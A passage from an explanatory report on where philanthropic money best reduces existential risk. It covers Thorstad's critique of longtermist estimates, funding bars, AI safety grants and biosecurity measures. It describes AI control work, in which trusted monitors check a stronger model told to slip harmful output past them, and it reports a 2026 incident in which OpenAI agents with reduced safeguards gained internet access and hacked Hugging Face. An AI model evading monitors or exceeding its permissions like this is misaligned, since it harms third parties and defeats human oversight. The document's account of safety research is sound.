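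*V* also does not cancel if the grants lead to different kinds of future. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes a scenario in which humanity survives by setting up semi-authoritarian states but then remains in a stable dystopia. If life there is half as good as it would otherwise have been, preventing extinction in this way is worth half as much. A funder might then prefer an institutional project that hardly changes the chance of survival but makes a better future more likely.

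Timing matters for a similar reason. A grant that removes a basis point of risk in the 2080s helps only if humanity survives until then. If there is a 10% chance of extinction before then, the grant is worth at least a tenth less than one that removes the same amount of risk now.

The pandemic calculation also assumed that the population would recover. If it stayed a tenth smaller forever, the loss would be a tenth of all future lives as well as a tenth of present ones. Removing one basis point of that risk would then be worth as much as removing 0.1 basis points of extinction risk. The biosecurity grant would be worth 0.2 in total, compared with 0.12 for the AI grant, and would be the better choice for every value of *V*.

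Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that a population's recovery from a disaster is far from certain. They compare three accounts of how people decide how many children to have. In one, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, land and other natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the population is back to its old size. In another, social norms determine family size, so survivors have the same number of children as before and the population stays smaller.

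The third account is the Barro–Becker model, which economists use to study modern birth rates. After a disaster, labour is scarce and wages rise. Parents can afford more children, but they give up more income when they take time off to raise them. When Alexandrie and Eden ran the model with standard values, the population partly recovered from losses of less than about 13%. After larger losses, it shrank further, so the long-run loss was proportionally greater than the original one. A war that destroyed half the capital and killed half the people would leave wages unchanged, and the population would stay at half its former size.

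To turn this into a comparison of grants, Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments already divide their safety budgets sensibly according to their own short-sighted goals. The cheapest ways of saving present lives have then gone, and what remains costs about the same per life for every risk. A longtermist donor should therefore look for disasters whose long-run losses are large compared with their immediate losses:

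long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

Extinction has a ratio of 1 because it takes 100% of both. A disaster from which the population soon recovers has a ratio near 0, but one that permanently shrinks the population by the proportion it kills also has a ratio of 1. If smaller disasters have that permanent effect, preventing extinction has no special advantage.

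They also consider combining malaria nets with a grant of capital. Nets save a life for about $5,000, and another $40,000 would give the survivor the world's average amount of capital per person. If the Barro–Becker model of fertility holds forever, this $45,000 package permanently enlarges the population. By their rough calculation, it would then save about 1,000 times as many lives per dollar as biosecurity spending does according to one published estimate.

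Alexandrie and Eden do not take this figure literally, and funders should not either. One extra survivor today changes the population in a million years only if parents' choices follow the same pattern throughout, despite every change in technology and policy. Alexandrie and Eden also accept that resource limits could return, for example if groups with high birth rates came to dominate the population. The assumption about governments is also doubtful, given how little they spend even on protecting their own citizens. If extinction risks are unusually neglected, cheap ways to reduce them will remain. The argument is more persuasive as a reason not to treat every non-extinction disaster as temporary, which favours biosecurity and the prevention of war.

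### How long the future is likely to last

A funder who compares existential risk grants with malaria nets can't cancel *V* from the comparison. Thorstad argues that longtermists have greatly overestimated *V*, partly by confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods.

Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10 quadrillion future lives over a billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all those people to live. For even a one in 100 million chance (a millionth of a percentage point) of surviving that long, it would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. Reducing the total risk by Bostrom's amount would therefore require an enormous reduction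 in the risk per century, and people alive today have little control over the risk in most of those centuries.

Thorstad's other main objection is that continuing risk makes each reduction less valuable. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and *v* people live in each century that humanity survives. Before anyone acts, the expected number of future lives is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

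If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect 4 more centuries' worth of lives. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 2%, humanity can expect 49 centuries' worth, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. The gain is half a century's worth of lives in both cases, although the first reduction is ten times as large. People saved from a 20% risk this century face another 20% risk in the next one, so their descendants probably won't last long. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*, an account of another of Thorstad's papers, that a pessimist about the level of risk therefore has a weaker case for reducing it than an optimist does, unless the risk later falls.

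If ten billion people live in each century, removing one basis point of this century's risk saves an expected 100 million lives when the continuing risk is 1% a century, but only 5 million when it is 20%.

Thorstad applies this to a widely cited 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. Using the highest of their three risk estimates, they estimated that a $250 billion programme that reduced biological risk by 1% of its starting level would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. Thorstad adds a continuing risk of 20% a century and assumes that the programme reduces risk only this century. The cost then rises to between $250 and $1,000, above his benchmark of $100 for good global health work. With a continuing risk of 1% a century, the cost is between $13 and $50, which is below the benchmark.

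Those results depend heavily on the cost of reducing risk. If biological risk is 2% a century, removing a hundredth of it for $250 billion costs $125 billion per basis point. The $20 million grant in the worked example works out at $200 million per basis point, about 600 times less. Even with a continuing risk of 20%, the grant saves present and future lives for about $40 each. Thorstad's argument undermines the claim that any tiny reduction in existential risk has astronomical value, but it doesn't show that inexpensive reductions are poor value for money.

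The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will fall to a very low level and stay there if people survive the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point then saves a billion lives, 200 times as many as when the risk stays at 20%.

According to Harris, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none of them convincing. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by that much. People may spend more on safety as they grow richer, which Thorstad considers the best argument. But new technology seems to create the worst risks, and extra spending may not keep up with it. Settlements on other planets would offer some protection from asteroids but little from engineered diseases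 or hostile AI.

Readers of the summary objected that Thorstad had left out advanced AI, the main reason to expect safer times. Wei Dai suggested that a civilisation that had already made all the important discoveries could defend itself against every known threat and would face no more surprises. Another reader thought that the danger of AI escaping human control would return in every century. Thorstad had set the question aside in a footnote as too large for one paper. That omission leaves a gap in his case, but defenders of the time of perils hypothesis still have to show why risk would stay low for thousands of years, and hoping that AI will somehow keep it low is a weak argument.

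Among existential risk grants, the dispute matters most for those with lasting effects. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, halving it for one century adds half a century's worth of lives, while halving it permanently adds five centuries' worth. An institution that kept risk lower for many generations could be worth ten times as much as a project with the same immediate effect. But later governments can abolish institutions, so a funder should count only the centuries of lower risk it has reason to expect.

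### Funding bars

A funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. Suppose a funder has $100 million and expects three groups of proposals. The best group would use $40 million at a cost of $100 million per basis point, the next would use $60 million at $500 million per basis point, and the last would use $200 million at $2 billion per basis point. The money runs out at the end of the second group, so the bar is $500 million per basis point. If the budget tripled, the bar would be $2 billion per basis point. A funder that intends to spend over many years must also guess what opportunities will appear later, since money held back from a weak grant now could pay for a stronger one in five years.

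What a funder should pay also depends on what else the money could do. If malaria nets save a life for $5,000, a funder who counts only people now alive should pay at most $4.1 billion per basis point of extinction risk removed (820,000 lives × $5,000). *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* suggests that spending on existential risk could approach such a limit over the coming decades. Its author thinks that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, which would save present lives 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities. Removing the next might cost over $100 billion and be less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. After that, the case for spending more would depend on valuing future generations.

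The bar also depends on how soon a catastrophe is likely. A reader commenting on *thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* thought the whole future might depend on the next few years. The reader pointed out that if extinction were only five years away, saving a child from malaria would add five years of life rather than forty, so malaria nets would have to save a life for £625, rather than £5,000, to be as good as they seem now. The reader also thought work to slow AI down could cost as little as $1 million per basis point.

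Most of the answers SoGive collected were around $1 billion. One contributor, who had suggested a range of $100 million to $1 billion, warned that the figures were off the cuff and not at all robust.

Coefficient Giving has published only parts of its funding bar for existential risk. In a 2021 podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra, who worked there when it was called Open Philanthropy, estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. She was estimating what the foundation's last dollar might achieve if spent on research into responding faster to new pathogens. Cotra presented the estimate as conservative, meaning that the foundation hoped to find better uses for the money.

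Such a figure can show that longtermist spending is worthwhile, but it doesn't help much in choosing between grants. At $20 billion per basis point, saving a present life costs about $24,000, so the last dollar spent would do less good than a dollar spent on malaria nets unless future people count. The figure would also exclude very little if used as a bar. The $20 million grant from the worked example would still pass if its chance of success were 0.05% instead of 5%.

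In practice, Open Philanthropy has relied on ranking grants. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a large rival source of longtermist money disappeared, and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a higher bar. It ended the pause in January 2023, after staff had sorted past grants into tiers and decided which tiers they would still fund. Staff can rank grants without agreeing on the value of the future or the exact price of a basis point of risk reduction. But they can only compare an AI grant with a biosecurity grant if both are on the same list, and they still have to judge what each would achieve.

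## What money buys in AI safety

An AI safety grant reduces risk only if somebody acts differently because of it. A company might change how it trains its models, a government might pass a rule, or a mathematician might take up a new subject. Most grantees can deliver the research, test or course they promised, but they have much less control over whether anyone uses it.

The table lists four unusually large AI grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2026. All four appear in its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). "Alignment" means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend.

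| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Start a large organisation for theoretical and experimental alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Expand a laboratory that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Expand public data and tests that track AI progress, and study the economics of AI |
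| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to begin with | Encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety |

### Technical research

Redwood Research works on AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to get around its safeguards. In one common arrangement, a weaker model that the developer trusts reads everything a stronger model writes and sends the most suspicious passages to a person. Researchers test this by telling the stronger model to get something harmful past the checks. If the stronger model keeps failing, the developer can use it with some confidence without first working out its goals.

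A developer then has to adopt the checks and keep them running, although they cost money and slow the product down. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had taken up this kind of work. This is good evidence that other specialists find the work useful, but weaker evidence that the checks would hold against a model much more capable than the people who designed them.

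Resolution wants stronger assurance than such tests can give. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. One of its methods is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth. Researchers would try to prove that unsafe behaviour becomes acceptably unlikely if training runs long enough on enough data. Resolution acknowledges that such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. It plans to prove results about an idealised training process and then make real training as close to it as possible.

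Resolution's work on debate could fail even if the mathematics is right. A proof might show that debate is safe once both systems have learned to play it perfectly, but training might never get them to that point. Resolution hopes that a second line of research, on how neural networks learn, will show when training falls short and how to prevent it. Even then, the results would only help if companies used them. Resolution says that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their largest models. It also thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, possibly before the research is ready.

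The evidence so far covers Resolution's growth but not its research. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that in its first couple of months Resolution raised the $160 million, merged with the research group Timaeus, found offices and grew to nearly 30 staff. It aims to have 40 to 80 within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving can therefore keep about a third of the grant if Resolution can't use it.

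Several of Resolution's researchers came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, so the government would have funded some of their work anyway. The grant's effect is the difference between what they achieve at Resolution and what they would have achieved in government, plus whatever the new recruits and computing power add.

### Testing and investigating models

Coefficient Giving has paid for tests of dangerous abilities, including Cybench, which measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. Evaluators use both to test new models before release. The results reduce risk only if they reach someone able and willing to delay a release or add safeguards.

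Tests also become obsolete as AI models improve. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of software tasks an AI system can complete, judged by how long a person would need. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger noted that METR was struggling to continue these measurements because new models could already do its tasks. A donor who wants useful tests five years from now has to keep funding new ones.

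Epoch AI mainly publishes information about how fast AI is improving and how much computing power it uses, which companies have little commercial reason to release. The British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch's work. These citations show that the work reaches officials, but not that it has changed a decision. The new grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity.

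The clearest recent example of outside scrutiny is the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* recounts how two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August. METR took no payment from OpenAI. Philanthropic support makes it easier for investigators to refuse a company's money, but a grant for investigations achieves very little unless the company lets them enter the building and read its records.

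### Policy work

Policy grants pay for proposals, the data behind them, and people who can explain them to officials. Coefficient Giving has funded the American research organisations RAND and the Center for a New American Security to study how computer chips could enforce limits on their own use and how companies could stop thieves from copying a trained model. Somebody then has to turn the findings into a law or regulation, win enough votes for it, and enforce it. A funder that pays only for research may get good proposals that nobody promotes. The policy achievements that Coefficient Giving listed in 2025 were studies and datasets, which come early in that process.

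The source of the money also matters in this area. Coefficient Giving argues that a conservative group has more influence if its donors are recognisably conservative, and that a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Many grantees also want to avoid relying on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If a group won't accept more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million elsewhere, it can take only $1 million from the foundation. Another $1 million from other donors would let its budget grow by $2 million.

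Partly for this reason, Coefficient Giving claims that it can usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. It made the claim in an appeal for new donors, so the figure deserves some caution. But the mechanism is plausible, and a second donor may therefore achieve more than the first with the same amount of money.

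### Training people

MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, began as a student side project. Coefficient Giving gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and admitting 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

That percentage probably overstates what the programme adds, because people who can get into something so selective might have found safety jobs without it. If 80 out of 100 fellows enter the field but 60 would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20 people. It may also have made the other 60 better researchers, which is harder to measure.

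BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people through online courses. Its graduates need jobs, but Resolution, the newest large employer in AI safety, may not have many for beginners. It does not currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that its recruitment could reduce their opportunities elsewhere. Other graduates will join AI companies, where they may end up making products more capable.

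Tsimerman's institute is meant to recruit people at the other end of the profession. He holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so mathematicians who would ignore a safety organisation may listen to him. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million 12 days after its first conversation with him. The institute is too new to judge by results. It will need problems that are mathematically interesting and relevant to real AI systems, and finding these may be harder than solving them. Resolution similarly suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

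### What AI companies will pay for themselves

Companies have commercial reasons to pay for much alignment research, since customers dislike models that deceive them or ignore instructions. Anthropic, for instance, has studied whether AI agents can find ways to train deception, flattery and other common failures out of a model. A donor who paid for the same work would mostly be saving the company money.

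AI companies have less reason to fund research that might show their whole approach to be unsafe. Resolution decided against joining an AI company partly so that it could speak out if it found only obstacles to alignment. It also believes that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute, on the grounds that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said the gift would not influence which projects the fund chose. Such gifts help, but a company can stop making them when money is short or the findings are unwelcome.

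Investigations of a company's own accidents are the most difficult case. A company needs to know how its systems failed, and OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the Hugging Face incident. But companies have little incentive to pay for a public report that blames their management or gives regulators a reason to act. If a company does pay, readers will wonder whether the investigators held back. Independent investigation is therefore a good use of philanthropic money, if the company cooperates.

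Philanthropists are not entirely independent of the industry either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Money for scrutinising the companies would then depend on how highly investors value them. Tuna and Moskovitz already have this problem on a smaller scale. They moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. Forbes India reports that they wanted to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit personally from the stake, but they will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

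### What governments spend

Public spending on AI safety is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. Its American counterpart started with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024.

The institute's Alignment Project had over £27 million available by February 2026 and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Besides public money, the total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the fund, and further support from Microsoft and others, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole fund.

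Unlike donors, governments can require companies to submit to tests, and their official institutes can handle classified information. A donor who trains evaluators or develops a test that such an institute adopts may therefore achieve more than the size of the gift suggests.

### What it costs to remove a unit of risk

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of the cost of reducing AI risk, and the few available figures are assumptions or guesses. Jones's baseline case implies a cost of about $1.1 trillion per basis point of risk reduction. That is roughly a million times the $1 million that a reader of SoGive's survey suggested for slowing AI down.

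*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model to estimate how much moving computing power to safety research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A hypothetical company initially uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the model, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, the chance falls to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months. If the chance starts at 25%, the same loss of services reduces it to 14%.

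Gan presents these results as a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as estimates of real probabilities. Gan assumes a particular rate at which safety knowledge reduces danger, and that rate is what a donor would like to know. Only a company or its regulator can make the decision the model describes. A charity can't redirect half of OpenAI's computing power, though it can buy some for its own researchers.

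A funder can still estimate what chance of success would justify a grant's cost. At $1 billion per basis point of risk removed, which is around what most of SoGive's contributors suggested, Resolution's $160 million must remove 0.16 basis points in expectation. If success would prevent one AI catastrophe in a hundred, it would remove 10 basis points on Ord's estimate of the risk, so the grant would need only a 1.6% chance of success. On the tournament superforecasters' estimate, success would remove 0.38 basis points, so the grant would need a 42% chance. A funder who shares the superforecasters' view would need very strong evidence to approve it.

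### Limits on spending well

In 2021 Ord had little idea how anyone could spend a billion dollars a year on existential risk. Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than that to AI safety in 2026. Committing the money is easier than spending it, because grantees still have to find people and equipment.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. It now lets most grants go ahead once the lead investigator and one other person agree. It confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. Faster decisions leave less time to discover that a plan is weak, but a funder can limit the damage by releasing the money in stages, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution.

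Grantmakers' shortage of time also changes which grants are best. Suppose a grantmaker can renew a $20 million grant in one week, or spend ten weeks helping somebody start an organisation that needs $2 million. The renewal moves a hundred times as much money per week of work. Berger still thinks that helping to start new organisations can be the better choice, because those organisations may be able to use far more money later. Founders are also scarce. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in 2026 to find some, and hopes to attract people who now work at leading AI companies.

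Experienced researchers may be the hardest to find. If only 200 people can lead a certain kind of project and all of them already do, doubling their pay won't produce more research. Higher pay can help if it draws people out of other work, but AI companies pay some safety staff millions of dollars a year, which charities can't match. Resolution accepts that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting people who could have founded other organisations.

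Computing power is easier to buy. Resolution hopes that AI systems will do much of its research, so that it can use more money productively without hiring proportionally more people. If this works, it wants to raise at least ten times as much money. But AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch when a project depends on judgement, and Resolution is not confident that automation will succeed in time. Companies may also refuse to share their most advanced models with outsiders who lack expensive security, so part of any large research grant may have to pay for guards and secure computers.

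### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Some safety money may make AI more dangerous by helping companies develop it faster. Critics most often cite the $30 million that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, hoped for influence as well as research. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021.

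There was a reasonable case for the grant at the time. OpenAI presented itself as a non-profit devoted to safe AI, and it already had other funders, so withholding the grant would not have shut it down. Safety research done inside a leading developer is also more likely to reach its products than research done outside, which often doesn't. The donors had no financial stake in OpenAI's commercial success.

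Critics can reply that money for an organisation's safety work also helps it hire, build a reputation and compete. Another well-funded developer may also push its rivals to move faster. Defenders might answer that $30 million was trivial beside what OpenAI later raised. But Berger himself argues that the effects of early grants grow over time, citing MATS. If $250,000 could help turn a student project into a major source of safety researchers, $30 million might have mattered a great deal to a young AI company.

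A small speed-up in AI development could cancel the grant's benefits. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would reduce existential risk by one percentage point, because researchers would have longer to prepare. Each day of delay then reduces risk by about 0.27 basis points. If the grant removed one basis point of risk through Karnofsky's influence but brought advanced AI forward by four days, it did slightly more harm than good. Nobody knows the actual size of either effect, and the calculation would change if OpenAI had displaced a more reckless developer, since speeding up the safer of two companies could reduce risk.

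The case for a similar grant would be much weaker today. Leading AI companies can now raise enormous sums from investors, so a donor's contribution would buy little influence. Donors can avoid some of the problem by funding independent groups, but research from those groups can also speed up AI. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique Irving helped establish at OpenAI and DeepMind, is now the main alignment method, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. If Redwood's safeguards work, a company might release a powerful model that it would otherwise have withheld. Resolution plans to publish most of its work but to check first whether a result could be misused.

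## What money buys in biosecurity

Most spending on infectious disease goes to illnesses that people already catch. Health ministries vaccinate children against measles and treat tuberculosis, and they can judge a programme by how much it reduces illness. A funder concerned with extinction starts from the worst pathogen that someone could make and looks for measures that would protect people from it.

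A pathogen that is both extremely deadly and extremely contagious is unlikely to evolve naturally, because germs that kill their hosts quickly have less time to spread. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that each of the worst traits already exists in some disease. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and chickenpox can infect over 95% of a population. No known disease combines these traits, but biotechnology might one day let someone create one that does.

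A stockpile of vaccine against one virus does not protect against another, and an attacker can choose a weapon after learning what is in the stockpile. Coefficient Giving therefore wants measures that stop people from making a weapon, and defences that work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for biosecurity projects that closed in May, gives priority to protective equipment and clean air, technical safeguards such as DNA screening, policy work, and training people for the field. It lists detection by genetic sequencing, germicidal ultraviolet light and general-purpose medicines outside the core priorities, and states that projects in these areas are much less likely to be funded.

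### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen for misuse before a weapon exists. They compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The companies pay most of the running cost of screening, so donors can concentrate on improving the software, testing it, and campaigning for laws that make every company use it.

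The United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the government's standards institute has verified. They must also check their customers and report suspicious orders. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run any job that the software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

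Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy DNA from suppliers that don't screen orders. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan note in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that these suppliers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms have to compete with them. Screening is only as effective as the least careful supplier, so this gap matters a great deal. Two bills in Congress would help close it. A grant for advocacy could be unusually valuable because major American suppliers already support a law covering the whole market.

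Screening works best on sequences its designers anticipated. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening probably protects better against amateurs than against a state with its own equipment.

### Defences against an unknown pathogen

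Early detection aims to catch an outbreak after a release, while few people are infected. If infections double every four days, a warning 12 days sooner comes when there are an eighth as many cases. Doctors may notice a pathogen with a long incubation period only after it has spread widely, but sequencing could find it before patients feel ill. Ord put the cost of a mature version at about £100 a sample. The national wastewater network that Shulman and Thornley included in their package would cost $18.4 billion to build, far more than any donor in this field could pay. A donor can instead run a trial or argue for public money, and Coefficient Giving lists advocacy for government detection systems among the projects it might support.

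Respirators protect people from any pathogen that spreads through the air. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator cuts the airborne contaminants its wearer inhales by 90%. Coefficient Giving wants stockpiles of reusable respirators with replaceable filters for essential workers. If each cost $30, supplying ten million workers would cost $300 million.

Getting people to wear protection is harder than making it. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh during COVID-19, free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and cut symptomatic infections by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, and workers facing a much deadlier disease would have more reason to wear respirators. Even so, a respirator that cuts exposure tenfold in the laboratory may not cut infections tenfold.

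Filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours clean indoor air without anyone having to wear anything. A home-made cleaner that uses a box fan to pull air through furnace filters costs roughly $100. Engineers can measure how quickly it removes particles from a room, but it is harder to show how many infections it prevents in a school or office, because people also infect each other elsewhere. Coefficient Giving is looking for cheap ways to verify performance, and for devices that people could make quickly from common materials in an emergency.

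Two imperfect defences can stop an epidemic that neither would stop alone. If each infected person would otherwise infect six others on average, respirators that block 70% of transmission cut that number to 1.8, and clean air that blocks 60% cuts it to 2.4. The epidemic keeps growing with either one. With both, if their effects multiply, the number falls to 6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the epidemic dies out.

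Vaccines and drugs usually arrive after an outbreak has started, because developers need to know which pathogen to target. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year, a record, but more than a million people had already died. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie favoured vaccine methods and diagnostics that scientists could adapt to any new pathogen. Snyder-Beattie now leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, which gives such methods and diagnostics lower priority than respirators and clean air. One possible reason is that equipment can be stockpiled before an attack. Another is that drug companies and governments already want faster vaccines, so a donor's money adds less.

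Good defences may also discourage attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. An attacker who expects an outbreak to be contained has less reason to start one, although deterrence does not prevent accidents.

### What drives the 2017 estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much-cited cost estimate is for a broader programme, which would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century's protection at $250 billion. They assumed that it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably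 design the pathogen to defeat medical care. Their formula is:

cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is the cost of the programme, *N* is the expected number of extinctions in a century, *L* is the number of life-years an extinction would destroy, and *R* is the share of the risk the programme removes. The estimate of *L* assumes that ten billion people would be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and is rounded down to 10¹⁶ life-years.

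They estimated *N* in three ways. One used the informal survey from the 2008 Oxford conference, in which the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one.

Another estimate began with the risk of a laboratory accident. A detailed assessment had put the yearly chance that American research on dangerous pathogens would accidentally start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in an existential catastrophe.

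The last method extrapolated from past terrorist attacks and wars. Their death tolls roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is about three, so about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one attack happens each year and that a tenth of attacks on this scale would lead to extinction. The same method put the extinction risk from biological warfare at about a third of the risk from terrorism.

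| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Power laws | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The highest cost is about 12,500 times the lowest. Since *C*, *L* and *R* are the same in every row, the whole difference comes from *N*. The survey's two figures describe different dangers, natural and engineered, so the gap between them is not a margin of error. The laboratory method depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary". If it were 1 in 100, the cost would be between 31 cents and $16.

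The power-law result is also fragile. If each tenfold increase in deaths made attacks four times rarer instead of three, the risk from terrorism would be about ten times lower. The deadliest bioterrorist attack in the cited records killed five people, and the result depends on extending the pattern to an attack a billion times worse.

The main results use a fixed value of *L*, but *L* matters just as much. With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, the cost per life-year is $1,300 to $52,000 by the survey method and $190,000 to $16 million by the other two. Rich countries usually consider health care good value below $100,000 per life-year. A government that discounts at this rate should therefore fund the programme to prevent extinction only if it trusts the survey.

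But that comparison leaves out ordinary pandemics, which probably account for most of the programme's benefit to people now alive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's table includes nothing between attacks that kill up to 100,000 people and extinction. Suppose a pandemic like COVID-19 kills 20 million people once a century, and the programme prevents a fifth of those deaths. If each victim loses 50 years of life, as their table assumes for smaller attacks, the programme saves 200 million life-years at $1,250 each. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, so ten years might be a fairer assumption, which raises the cost to $6,250 per life-year. Either figure is good value by rich countries' standards, even if the programme does nothing about extinction.

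Later forecasts disagree on the value of *N*. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' 1% chance of extinction from engineered pandemics implies a cost of 25 cents per life-year, while the superforecasters' 0.01% implies $25. COVID-19 also gave reason to doubt *R*, since countries with health systems far above the minimum standard ran short of tests and protective equipment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their two more conservative methods rely on history and leave out new technology. That omission looks more serious now that AI may help attackers and biologists have begun to address a danger with no historical record.

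### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and mirror life would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and crops worldwide. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and experts estimate that it would take another 10 to 30 years.

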